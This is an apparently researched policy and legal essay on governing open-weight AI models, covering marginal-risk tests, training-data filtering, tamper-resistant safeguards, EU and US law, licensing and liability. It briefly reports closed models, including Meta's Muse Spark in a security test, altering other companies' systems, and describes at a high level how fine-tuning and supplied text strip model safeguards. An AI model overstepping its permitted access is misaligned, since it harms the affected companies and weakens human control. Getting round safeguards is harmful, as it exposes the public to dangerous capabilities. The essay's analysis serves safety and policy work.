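Comparing each release with existing alternatives can miss a cumulative increase in risk, because each release becomes one of the alternatives for the next. Suppose regulators allow any release that raises the success rate of some dangerous task by less than five percentage points. Ten developers then publish models one after another, each raising the rate by four points. Every release passes, but the rate has risen by 40 points. Each developer can truthfully say that its model added little, and nobody is responsible for the total.

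A developer that compares its model with the latest open releases faces an easier test each time those releases become more capable. Wallace and colleagues warn about this in their study and recommend considering absolute risk as well. Their comparison models in August 2025 included DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2. Less than a year later, the Inkling model card compared Inkling's general abilities with newer models such as DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6.

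Attackers can do more with open models now. On its *Open-weight models* page, the research group Epoch AI lists an October 2026 report that GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the updates. In OpenAI's study 14 months earlier, gpt-oss failed at every simulated network attack when given no hints. The tasks differ, so these results don't measure the exact increase.

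An open model and a closed one may be equally good at writing malware, but only the closed model's developer can still monitor and suspend its users. Test scores don't measure this difference, so a comparison based only on scores will underestimate the open model's added risk.

Zhang adds that marginal risk is hard to measure because researchers would have to agree on what people could do without the new model. Wallace and colleagues had to use test scores as a substitute. They acknowledge that other differences between models, such as ease of fine-tuning, could matter too.

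A marginal-risk assessment can reduce harm if it leads a developer to withhold a model that would add a lot of danger. It would be a much more useful record if the developer also compared the model with a fixed baseline, such as the best open model available on a particular date. Outsiders could then see how much risk has increased in total since that date, as well as how much the new model adds.

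#### Limits that don't depend on the last release

Tse and colleagues' framework, which sorts models into green, yellow and red zones, partly addresses this, because a model that crosses a red limit goes in the red zone no matter how similar it is to the last release. A model goes in the green zone only if the risk is broadly acceptable both for the published model and for harmful versions that others might make.

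The zone also depends on how much harm society can withstand, so better DNA screening could make it acceptable to release a model that was too dangerous a year earlier.

But Tse and colleagues also recommend lighter checks for open models that are much less capable than the best closed ones. As closed models improve, this could reduce the scrutiny of an open model whose abilities haven't changed. Under the framework, developers should still review periodically whether a series of releases has raised the total risk.

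Red limits could prevent serious harm if developers obeyed them. They also give outsiders a standard for judging Z.ai, because the company helped write the framework. But applying the limits involves enough judgement that a breach would be hard to prove unless a model had clearly crossed one. A developer that discovers after release that its model belongs in the red zone has to rely on hosts and other organisations to reduce the harm.

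### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

A developer can also try to stop a model from learning dangerous information. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training several language models from scratch, some with documents about risky biology and some without. Each model had 6.9 billion weights, which is small by current standards.

Training data contains far too many documents for people to read, so the researchers built a filter with two stages:

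1. A program searched every document for terms associated with hazardous biology. If it found fewer than two, the document stayed in the training data. This cleared about 92% of the documents at very little cost.
2. A small language model examined the remaining documents and estimated whether each one was hazardous or merely about biology. The researchers had trained it on 198,184 examples, including documents that experts had labelled.

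The researchers also tried a stricter filter that removed every document the keyword search flagged. It discarded 8.4% of the documents in the main training phase and 9.4% in the shorter final phase. Having the small language model review the flagged documents reduced the final-phase share to 5%. The researchers deliberately preferred removing harmless documents to missing dangerous ones.

The second stage used 0.83% as much computation as training the model, and the whole filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 processors. A developer that has the resources to train a large model therefore probably has the resources to filter its training data. Deciding what to remove is harder, and if the developer later finds that the filter missed something, it may have to retrain the model.

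#### How well the effect lasted

The researchers measured the models' dangerous knowledge with multiple-choice questions about subjects such as virology and genetic engineering. The questions are harmless in themselves, but someone who can answer them is more likely to know things useful for making a biological weapon. Filtered models did much worse on these questions, with no measurable loss of unrelated abilities.

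The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the filtered models on biology texts. The models substantially resisted relearning it for up to 10,000 training steps (in each step, the training program processes a batch of text and adjusts the weights), or 300 million tokens in total. Safeguards that developers add after the main training had failed more than ten times sooner.

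That is a large improvement in durability, but it may not be very expensive to overcome. The 300 million tokens are about 0.05% of the 550 billion used to train each model. Casper and colleagues estimate that thousands of steps of further training may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. The attacker would also need suitable text, and nobody knows how much of an obstacle that is.

Filtering the training data did not work when O'Brien and colleagues supplied the missing information in the prompt. A model that was not trained on a particular scientific paper could still use it to answer questions if someone pasted in the text or a web search tool retrieved it automatically. An additional safeguard helped against this, but no combination of safeguards the researchers tested withstood both further training and supplied information together.

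This matters because Wallace and colleagues attributed most of the improvement in their biology model to removing refusals and adding a web browser. Filtering the training data doesn't stop a model from using a browser. It may still help, because a model that knows little about a subject could be bad at finding and judging sources, as people often are. Casper and colleagues say that nobody has tested this directly on large models.

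#### Why OpenAI's filtering seemed to do little

OpenAI had also reduced the biology material in gpt-oss's training data by filtering out hazardous content and roughly halving several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues expected gpt-oss to do worse on biology than o4-mini, a similar model trained without the halving, but the two did about equally well.

This may be consistent with *Deep Ignorance*. OpenAI left about half of those biology datasets in place, which may have been enough for the model to learn the subject, while O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove all the hazardous material. Casper and colleagues conclude that the results of filtering probably depend on how developers do it, but developers rarely publish enough detail to compare their methods.

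Studies suggest that filtering training data works best when it removes an entire field of science or engineering. It has worked less well on narrow scientific topics and on general behaviour, such as being rude or complying with harmful requests. Thinking Machines acknowledges that larger models might also work out some of the missing information from the remaining data.

Filtering seems to be the best current measure for reducing expected harm, at least in biology. It weakens every copy of the model without anyone having to find the user, but it also makes the model less useful to a vaccine researcher who needs the same knowledge. A developer that keeps the filter and its test results also has good evidence of the precautions it took.

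### Why hacking skills are harder to remove

Moonshot took a similar approach to hacking by removing cyberattack material from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to The Next Web, this reduced the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%.

Without the removal, the score would have risen by 57.5 points from Moonshot's previous model to the new one. The removal prevented 9.5 points of that rise, or about a sixth, and doubled the model's failure rate on the test from 9.5% to 19%. That may have made the model somewhat less useful to attackers, but they could still download a far better hacking tool than the previous model.

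Hacking is probably harder to filter out of training data than biology because it overlaps so much with ordinary programming. To fix a security flaw, a programmer often has to understand how an attacker would use it. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can limit abilities so closely connected to useful ones. A developer could remove more programming material, but the model would then be worse at the work many people want it for.

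The scores also don't show how long the reduction would last. Kimi K3.1 Pro already has extensive knowledge of software, so further training might restore the missing skills much faster than it restored biology knowledge in O'Brien and colleagues' models. Moonshot's decision probably lowered the expected harm a little. The two scores also usefully record how much ability the company removed and how much it knowingly left in.

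### Safeguards that are meant to survive fine-tuning

Developers can also make a model harder to modify for harmful purposes by changing it after its main training. Some methods, called unlearning, try to make the model forget hazardous knowledge. Others expose the model to simulated tampering during training and adjust it until the safeguards hold.

These methods have usually withstood much more harmful training in their inventors' tests than in anyone else's. Casper and colleagues found that inventors often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples. When other researchers tested the methods, even the best held for only several hundred training steps, and many failed within a few dozen. Steps and examples aren't directly comparable, because a step can use more than one example, but Casper and colleagues regard the gap as real. Tse and colleagues cite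 a case in which ten examples undid a leading unlearning method.

Independent testers may test a safeguard better than its inventor because they try methods the inventor didn't anticipate. A safeguard can also look strong only because the tester chose poor settings for the attack. *TamperBench* (2026) tries to make the tests fairer by applying nine kinds of tampering to 21 open models, some with added defences. The researchers try a range of settings for each combination of model and attack. They also measure whether the model is still useful afterwards, since an attacker gains little from a model that no longer works properly.

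Defenders also have to keep the model useful. Casper and colleagues found that methods able to withstand repeated fine-tuning tended to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. A developer might reject such a method, even if it made the model much safer, because nobody would want the resulting model.

A newer idea is to train hazardous abilities into a separate part of the model, which the developer can leave out when it publishes the rest. This could let trusted researchers use the full model while everyone else gets a safer one. Tse and colleagues note that researchers have tried the method only on a small scale.

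For now, tamper-resistant training probably prevents little deliberate harm. It may delay someone with few skills, but only until a more skilled person publishes a modified copy. It can still provide useful evidence if the developer reports independent tests. A developer that relied only on its own figures would have a weaker defence in court, because published research had already shown that such figures can be badly misleading.

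### How many developers do any of this?

Very few developers report testing what others could make of their models. When Casper and colleagues looked for provenance techniques in the documents for ten leading model families from 2025, they also looked for four other safety measures. The numbers of families whose documents mentioned each one were:

| Measure | Families out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Selecting or filtering training data for safety | 6 |
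| Tamper-resistant training | 0 |
| Testing the model after tampering | 1 |
| Staged release | 0 |
| Methods for tracing derivatives | 0 |

gpt-oss was the only family with a tampering test. Even the count of six families in the first row may overstate how common filtering is, because some of their documents describe choosing data for later safety training, not removing hazardous material from the main training data.

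Developers may have used measures they didn't mention, and the survey stopped in October 2025, before Inkling's release. When the survey stopped, Z.ai's documents for GLM-4.5 mentioned none of the five measures. Z.ai has since released GLM-5.3 in stages and helped write a framework that recommends several of these measures, so practice may be improving.

Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* that most current tests were made for closed models and fail to account for the particular risks of open ones. They propose "proportional evaluation", which would take those risks into account. They checked 37 open model families released between January 2025 and April 2026 against four criteria, PE1 to PE4. Only one family met all four, and most met none.

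Missing records can make it harder to hold a developer to account. According to Casper and colleagues, Stability AI's report on the first version of Stable Diffusion doesn't mention selecting training data for safety. Plaintiffs suing the company allege that it knew the data contained child abuse imagery. If a developer has published nothing about its precautions, an injured person may need internal emails or a former employee's testimony to find out whether it took any.

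## What do current laws require of the developer who releases the weights?

Neither the EU's AI Act nor the main American state laws on advanced AI require a developer to know who downloads its weights. These laws mostly require it to test the model, document it and report serious incidents. The strictest duties apply only to very large models, and almost nobody who modifies a model is subject to any of them.

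### The EU's duties for general-purpose models

The AI Act regulates AI systems, such as chatbots, separately from the general-purpose models inside them. Under European Commission (2025) guidelines, a model normally counts as general-purpose if it can generate language, images or video and its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP, or individual calculations). Training a model with a billion weights typically takes about that many.

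The duties fall on the "provider", who is usually the original developer. A developer becomes a provider by making a model available in the EU for the first time in the course of a commercial activity, even free of charge or from another country. Uploading the model to a public site for download is enough, and the developer, not the site, is then the provider.

Some models also present what the Act calls systemic risk. The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and the Commission can add others whose abilities or impact are comparable. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists the duties for each group:

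| Duty | Models covered | Must the developer know who is downstream? |
|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for regulators | All, except exempt open models | No |
| Inform companies that build on the model | All, except exempt open models | No, a public page can serve everyone |
| Appoint an EU representative, if based elsewhere | All, except exempt open models | No |
| Adopt a copyright policy | All | No |
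| Publish a summary of the training content | All | No |
| Test the model and reduce systemic risks | Systemic risk | Not before release, but it helps afterwards |
| Report serious incidents | Systemic risk | Somebody has to tell the developer |
| Protect the model from theft | Systemic risk | No, but this achieves little once the weights are public |

Developers can therefore meet most of these duties just as well without knowing who the users are. Duties that continue after release are more difficult. The Commission expects developers to assess and reduce systemic risks throughout a model's life, which is much harder once the weights are public.

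The Commission's Code of Practice is a voluntary guide to meeting these duties. Özcan and colleagues explain that because open models are hard to monitor, the code encourages their developers to concentrate on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to downstream users. OpenAI, Google and Mistral AI, which all publish some open weights, signed the code, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports that Meta refused. A company that doesn't sign still has the same legal duties and must show the Commission that it meets them by other means.

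### What an open licence excuses

Developers of open models don't have to do the first three things in the table unless the model presents systemic risk. To qualify for this exemption, they must publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model, and they can't charge for it. The licence must also let anyone use, modify and redistribute the model.

A developer can set use restrictions like those in an acceptable-use policy and still qualify for this exemption. The Commission accepts safety terms that are proportionate and don't single out particular groups. It doesn't accept a ban on commercial use, or a requirement that companies get a separate licence once they have a certain number of users. Meta's Llama licences have contained a requirement like that, so those models wouldn't qualify.

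A developer can check the identity of everyone who downloads the model without losing the exemption, as long as it uses the personal data only for security. EU law therefore allows a developer to keep a list of recipients but doesn't require one.

The exemption leaves only the copyright policy and the training summary, and neither deals directly with misuse. The summary could still help plaintiffs like those suing Stability AI, because they could start from a public account of where the developer got its data.

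Some very capable models are below the line for systemic risk. A standard estimate of the computation needed to train a language model is

training compute ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

DeepSeek built R1 from its V3 model, which uses 37 billion weights for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. That comes to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training compute, a third of the EU's threshold, although R1 was close to the frontier when it came out. The Commission could still designate such a model individually. It also made reviewing the compute threshold one of its priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026).

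### When does a modifier become responsible?

Someone who changes a model becomes the provider of the new version only if the change significantly affects its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a guide, the European Commission looks at whether the change took more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

For ordinary fine-tuning, the number of weights is the same before and after, so it cancels out:

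modifier's share ≈ tokens used for fine-tuning / tokens used for original training

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on about 15.6 trillion tokens, using roughly 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A modifier would have to train it on about 5.2 trillion more tokens to use a third as much compute.

| Further training of Llama 3.1 405B | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Share of the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 short examples | 500,000 | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | 0.000003% |
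| A company's own documents | 100 million | 2.4 × 10²⁰ | 0.0006% |
| A large specialist collection | 100 billion | 2.4 × 10²³ | 0.6% |
| The Commission's line | 5.2 trillion | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 33% |

The cost of crossing the one-third threshold indicates who might do it. If a processor performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, reaching the threshold would cost about $18 million, while the calculations for the 1,000 examples would cost about $2. A modifier with $18 million to spend is probably a company that a regulator can find. The pseudonymous modifier who removes a model's refusals with a few dozen examples falls far below the threshold, and people who merge or compress models may do no training.

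If the modifier can't find out or estimate how much compute the original took, the Commission instead uses a fixed figure of a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for any other. Even the lower figure would allow someone to train an 8-billion-weight model on almost 700 billion more tokens.

The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently meet the compute threshold. It deliberately set the threshold high so that people could build on existing models without heavy paperwork. That is reasonable for a hospital fine-tuning a model on its own records. But compute is a poor measure of danger, because removing a model's safeguards takes little compute and can greatly change its risk.

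The Commission could still argue that a modification that used little compute had significantly changed a model's systemic risk, because the guidelines treat the one-third threshold as only indicative. Modifiers get little warning of this from the Commission's FAQ, which describes crossing the threshold as the specific circumstance in which they become providers. The guidelines aren't legally binding, and the EU's Court of Justice would make the final decision.

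A chain of modifiers could also avoid the test. If three strangers in turn each add a fifth of the original compute, the model has had 60% more training, but none of them has exceeded the threshold alone.

Modifiers who do cross it need to document only their own changes and the data they used. But if the original model had systemic risk, they also take on all the duties for systemic risk.

The Commission justifies the one-third line on the grounds that the original developer can't reasonably foresee how larger modifications would change a model's systemic risk. This implies that the developer should foresee at least some smaller modifications, including the removal of refusals. On that reading, EU law requires the original developer of a very large model to plan for unknown modifiers.

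### What changed in 2026

The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the AI Act, took effect on 27 July 2026. It postponed most rules for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* notes that the package didn't postpone the duties for general-purpose models. The original developer's duties therefore apply now, while many duties on companies that build products won't apply for another year or more.

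One of the postponed rules does depend on the model's developer and the company building on it knowing each other. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the maker of a high-risk system and the supplier of the AI model inside it must agree in writing on what information and technical help the supplier will provide. Free and open-source components are exempt unless they are general-purpose models. A company that builds hiring software on a downloaded copy of gpt-oss-120b has had no contact with OpenAI, so either the two would have to make an agreement or a court would have to accept the standard licence as one. The rule applies to hiring software from December 2027.

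The Omnibus also added the ban on systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child abuse material. For systems not designed to generate such material, the ban applies only if it is a foreseeable and reproducible result "without requiring significant technical modification" and reasonable safeguards are missing. If an image model produces it only after someone else has retrained the model, the original developer probably hasn't broken the ban. The developer's position is less clear if a user only has to load a ready-made adapter, which takes little skill.

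Lawmakers considered open releases specifically. When people get around a system's safeguards, its provider must take corrective measures, but only those that are reasonable given how the provider released the system. A company that runs an image generator on its own website would have to do much more than one that published the weights two years ago.

### Enforcement so far

The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, published by the Commission, lists what its AI Office can do if informal talks with a developer fail. The office can demand information or access to the model, require the developer to reduce risks, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover. It can also ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

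The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, reports that more than 30 developers received them, though the Commission didn't publish the full list. In September a spokesman said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", according to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026).

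These steps followed incidents in which closed models broke into other companies' systems. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by October the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, and lawyers disagreed about whether the Act covered the incidents. One reason for doubt, according to Huxiu, is that the Act excludes models that a company is still developing and hasn't put on the market. Publishing weights puts a model on the market, so an open release is easier to bring under the Act than an internal test.

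No enforcement case against an open-weight release appears to be public yet. A recall order wouldn't affect the copies people already have. A fine would be more effective because the developer can pay it no matter where the copies are.

Developers also have until August 2027 to bring models released before 2 August 2025, such as Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek R1, into compliance. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b three days after that cutoff, so the extension does not apply to it.

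### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Huxiu notes that retraining counts towards the total. These developers must publish a report on each new model when they release it and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, meaning risks that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

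Publishing weights counts as releasing a model under SB 53, since the law covers making a model available for others to use, modify or copy. A developer therefore can't avoid the law by giving its model away. The developer doesn't have to know who the users are.

The reporting duty is less suited to open models. One type of critical incident is an unauthorised modification of a model's weights that leads to death or injury. Open-model licences normally authorise people to modify the weights, so this category would rarely apply. Developers must also report actual harm from a catastrophic risk, however it comes about. They may learn of it from the news, and SB 53 lets members of the public report incidents directly to the state.

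New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it largely follows California's law, but it gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. An Illinois law lists both development and deployment as regulated activities, although Huxiu says the main disclosure duties still begin at deployment.

SB 53's high compute threshold protects small developers but also leaves out important open models. Llama 3.1 405B was trained with 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, less than half the threshold, and DeepSeek V3 with about a thirtieth of it. Someone who modifies an open model is even less likely to be covered, because the law applies to developers that have themselves used that much compute.

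### The California bill that covered derivatives

SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have dealt with unknown modifiers much more directly. The bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million to train. If someone fine-tuned one with fewer than 3 × 10²⁵ operations, or for less than $10 million, the result would have counted as a derivative, and the original developer would have kept certain duties towards it.

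The developer had to take reasonable care that neither the model nor its derivatives would cause or enable critical harm, such as mass deaths or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack. It couldn't release the model if an unreasonable risk of such harm remained. It also had to take reasonable care that people could trace harm to the model or derivative that caused it, as far as possible. With today's methods, this might have meant adding a fingerprint before release and keeping the records needed for provenance tests.

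Critics worried about the bill's requirement that developers be able to shut down their models. Developers can't shut down copies of the weights that other people hold, so the bill at first seemed to ban open release. The final version applied the requirement only to models and derivatives that the developer controlled, so Meta, for example, would have had to be able to shut down its own copies but not other people's.

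Open developers also objected that they can't control what strangers do. They can't, but the bill required only reasonable care. A developer can fine-tune its own model as an attacker would, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and decide not to publish if the result is too dangerous. It is harder to determine how much risk is "unreasonable". A developer could have tested carefully and still not known whether a court would agree with its decision.

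Newsom's main objection was that a law based on size and cost could give people false confidence, because smaller models might turn out to be just as dangerous. DeepSeek released R1 four months later. SB 53 kept the compute threshold anyway, but dropped the duties concerning derivative models.

### Does federal policy cover open weights?

The United States has no federal law that requires a developer to test a model before publishing its weights. President Biden's 2023 executive order introduced reporting requirements for developers of advanced AI, but President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025.

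The Trump administration has since started a voluntary safety review. Little is public about it, but MacCarthy wrote in August 2026 that it apparently left out open-weight models. He attributes this partly to a campaign by the chip maker Nvidia and the Little Tech Association, an industry group. They were mainly fighting proposals to restrict Chinese open models, and he thinks the exclusion of open-weight models from the review gave them more than they needed.

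MacCarthy gives the example of Meta's Muse Spark. Version 1.1, a closed model, altered another company's systems during a security test. Meta planned to publish the weights of version 1.2. He argues that it would make no sense to test the newer model less strictly just because anyone will be able to download it. He is right, and because Meta can't recall the weights once they are published, there is reason to test it more strictly.

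The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed in September. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) reports that six American companies agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. The six include Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI, which all publish open weights, so the auditors may examine how they decide on such releases. But the accord is voluntary, and the reported commitments don't include a test that a model must pass before its developer publishes the weights.

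### China's position

China's main rules on generative AI, the Interim Measures of 2023, apply to both open and closed models. Özcan and colleagues describe them as mostly about content control, intellectual property and users' rights. The measures regulate services offered to the public in China, so they affect a company that runs a chatbot much more than a developer that only uploads weights. They do not cover a foreign fraudster who uses a copy of Qwen.

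The government also supports a broader AI Safety Governance Framework, which began as voluntary guidance. Version 3.0 came out in September 2026. The 2025 version had already warned that flaws in an open foundation model can spread to models that others build on it.

China's leaders haven't decided how open the country's models should be. In July 2026 President Xi Jinping called for encouraging "open source and openness", which some observers took as a firm commitment to open weights. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, disagrees, because Xi said in the same speech that AI must be secure and controllable.

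Webster infers that Chinese officials didn't consider DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk, since they could have stopped each release and didn't. He doubts that fear of dissidents would change their minds, because people in China already need to verify their identity to reach a large audience online. He thinks a serious cyber threat to Chinese interests is more likely to do so. Officials also have reasons to keep allowing open releases, which have spread Chinese technology around the world and put pressure on American companies' prices.

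### Should governments ban or license dangerous weights?

MacCarthy thinks a safety review means little unless the government can ban a model that fails it. Under a licensing law, a developer would need permission before publishing weights above some level of risk. The government would then use its power before release, the only time it can affect every copy.

A review of an open model should assess what the model can do after someone has removed its safeguards. This would address the common objection that review is pointless because anyone can remove them. MacCarthy replies to that objection by noting that people can also remove safeguards from closed models, for instance by fine-tuning them, but this is a weak answer because the company running a closed model can still close the account. MacCarthy's own example shows why the review should cover a model without safeguards. A researcher at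 the non-profit CivAI asked a Chinese open model without guardrails how to make poliovirus, and it answered. A licensing authority would need to know whether the answer was accurate and more useful than what people could already find.

#### Free speech

In the United States, a licensing law might violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections anyway.

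The closest First Amendment precedents concern computer code. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court agreed that code is speech but let the government restrict a program that broke copy protection, because of what the program did. Weights look more like the program in *Corley*, since people don't read them to learn what a developer thinks, as they can with source code. Henderson and Lemley's argument that weights are purely functional would help the government defend restrictions on releasing them, but it hurts developers who want to claim copyright.

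On the other side, researchers do publish weights to share their findings, and a model can contain its developer's choices about what to say. If courts therefore treat releasing weights as speech, requiring a licence would be a prior restraint, meaning that the government decides before publication whether someone may speak. American courts are especially suspicious of such rules. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court required film censors to decide quickly, submit to prompt court review, and prove that a ban is justified. A licensing law for weights could include all three safeguards, but a secret review with no deadline or published standard would be much harder to defend.

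#### Small developers

A university that has trained a modest model probably can't afford the kind of worst-case test that OpenAI ran on gpt-oss. Lawmakers usually protect small developers with a compute or revenue threshold, but a compute threshold can also exempt a very capable model, such as DeepSeek V3.

A law could instead apply to any model with dangerous abilities, but a developer would then have to test its model to find out whether the law required it to test. The law could reduce this burden by requiring a short, cheap screening of every model and full testing only of those that score high. The screening would miss some abilities that appear only after fine-tuning.

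#### Models from other countries

A national licensing requirement binds only developers within that country's jurisdiction, but its citizens can download models from anywhere. If the US government refused Meta permission to publish a model, Alibaba could still publish an equally capable one from China. The requirement would burden American developers but do very little to hinder Americans who wanted to misuse an open model.

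The EU's rules apply to foreign developers, but the open-source exemption makes them harder to enforce. A foreign developer normally has to appoint a representative in the EU whom regulators can contact, but developers of exempt open models don't. A small foreign developer with no office or income in Europe could ignore a letter from the Commission, and collecting a fine from it would be difficult.

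MacCarthy suggests making safety compliance a condition of selling in the US market, for both open and closed models. This could influence companies such as Z.ai, which gives away weights but also sells subscriptions and could lose customers. It would have little effect on a developer that earns nothing in the US. MacCarthy also sees the condition as leverage in talks with China, because exempting open models gives the Chinese government less reason to cooperate. China's agreement would matter a lot because, as Webster points out, its government can stop Chinese companies from publishing weights, which no American or European licence can do.

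## Can the developer be made liable for harm done by people nobody can identify?

No court appears to have held the original developer of an open-weight model liable for what a stranger did with it. Victims have good reason to sue the developer, who is easy to find and often has money. To win, they need a legal rule that makes the developer pay for harm someone else caused.

### What an unknown culprit can be expected to pay

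Suppose someone alters an open-weight model and uses it for a fraud that costs its victims $10 million. Investigators find the culprit in 5% of such cases, and the culprits they find own $200,000 on average. The victims can then expect to recover:

expected payment = chance of finding the culprit × what the culprit can pay = 0.05 × $200,000 = $10,000

If investigators find one culprit in twenty, and culprits can pay only 2% of the losses they cause, victims recover a thousandth of their losses on average. Finding every culprit would alone raise that only to 2%, while full payment by the culprits who are found would alone raise it to 5%.

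In theory, courts could make up for the culprits who escape by making those who are caught pay more. If each culprit had a 5% chance of being caught, those caught would have to pay 20 times the $10 million harm, or $200 million. A person with $200,000 can't pay that, so the larger penalty wouldn't deter them further.

The economist Steven Shavell explained in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) that people who can't pay for all the harm they might cause have too little reason to be careful and too much reason to take part in risky activities. They also have little reason to buy liability insurance, because it would mostly cover losses they couldn't pay anyway.

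The problem affects careless people as well as criminals. Imagine a hobbyist who could spend $1,000 testing an altered model before uploading it, and so cut the chance of a $10 million accident from 2% to 1%. The test would save other people $100,000 on average. If the hobbyist's expected payment after an accident is $10,000, the test saves the hobbyist only $100. (Prison can deter people who have no money, but investigators still have to find them.)

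Suing a wealthy developer can be worth more to a victim than suing the culprit, even if the chance of winning is small. A 1% chance of winning the full $10 million is worth $100,000 before legal costs, compared with $10,000 for the claim against the culprit.

### Was it negligent to publish the weights?

In a negligence case, the victim must show that the developer owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and thereby caused the harm. *Untangling AI Openness* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2026) describes several obstacles in American law.

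The fraud victims' case would probably fail at once because American courts generally don't award damages in negligence for purely financial losses. Someone who suffered a physical injury would have a better chance.

Open-source licences also almost always disclaim liability. The disclaimer could defeat a claim by a company that accepted the licence and built a faulty chatbot on the model. It should matter much less when the victim is a stranger who never agreed to the licence.

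The victim must then show that the harm wouldn't have happened without the developer's carelessness. If the culprit could have downloaded an equally capable model from someone else, the developer can argue that its release made no difference. This argument is the legal counterpart of marginal risk and has the same weakness, because comparing each release with the available alternatives can overlook the combined effect of many releases.

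Courts have occasionally let plaintiffs recover damages without proving which defendant caused their harm. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), women whose mothers had taken a harmful drug while pregnant couldn't tell which company had made the pills. California's supreme court let them claim from several makers in proportion to their market shares. That was reasonable because the pills were essentially identical. The approach is harder to apply to open models because they differ in what they can do and how carefully their developers tested them, and nobody knows each model's share of misuse.

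#### When the harm is someone else's crime

A developer can also argue that the culprit's crime, not the release, was the legal cause of the harm. American courts often accept this argument. But under the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, a crime doesn't excuse a defendant whose negligence lay in making that kind of crime likely. A plaintiff would argue that publishing a model with dangerous abilities fits this description.

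The developer's own tests could help either side. A plaintiff would have to prove that OpenAI foresaw tampering, and the company's attempt to make gpt-oss dangerous shows that it did. The attempt also shows that OpenAI took the danger seriously and had grounds for thinking the added risk was small. Nobel and colleagues worry that such records give developers a reason to keep their safety evaluations secret, or perhaps not to do them.

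A lawsuit over a closed model shows how hard it is to sue a developer over a user's violence. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that a woman is suing OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI replies that it couldn't have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone. The developer of an open-weight model could argue this more convincingly, since it never receives the user's messages. The plaintiff would have to base the case on the decision to publish the weights.

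Nobel and colleagues conclude that releasing dangerous weights, the most irreversible kind of openness, "may carry the least legal risk". A developer that gives up control could argue that it had no way to prevent the harm, though no court has yet accepted such an argument for an open-weight model. Developers still have an incentive to give up control, because a company that monitors its users gives plaintiffs many more decisions to criticise.

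### Are weights a defective product?

Under strict product liability, a manufacturer is liable if a defect in its product caused harm, so the victim does not have to prove carelessness. But plaintiffs must persuade the court that an AI model is a product. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), an article from the University of Minnesota's law journals, notes that courts have typically treated software as a service.

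The best-known ruling the other way is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, in which a mother sued the company behind the Character.AI chatbot after her 14-year-old son's suicide. According to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*, the company argued that strict product liability didn't apply because its chatbot was software, not a tangible good. In May 2025 a federal court in Florida rejected this argument and let the product claims continue, without deciding whether the chatbot was defective.

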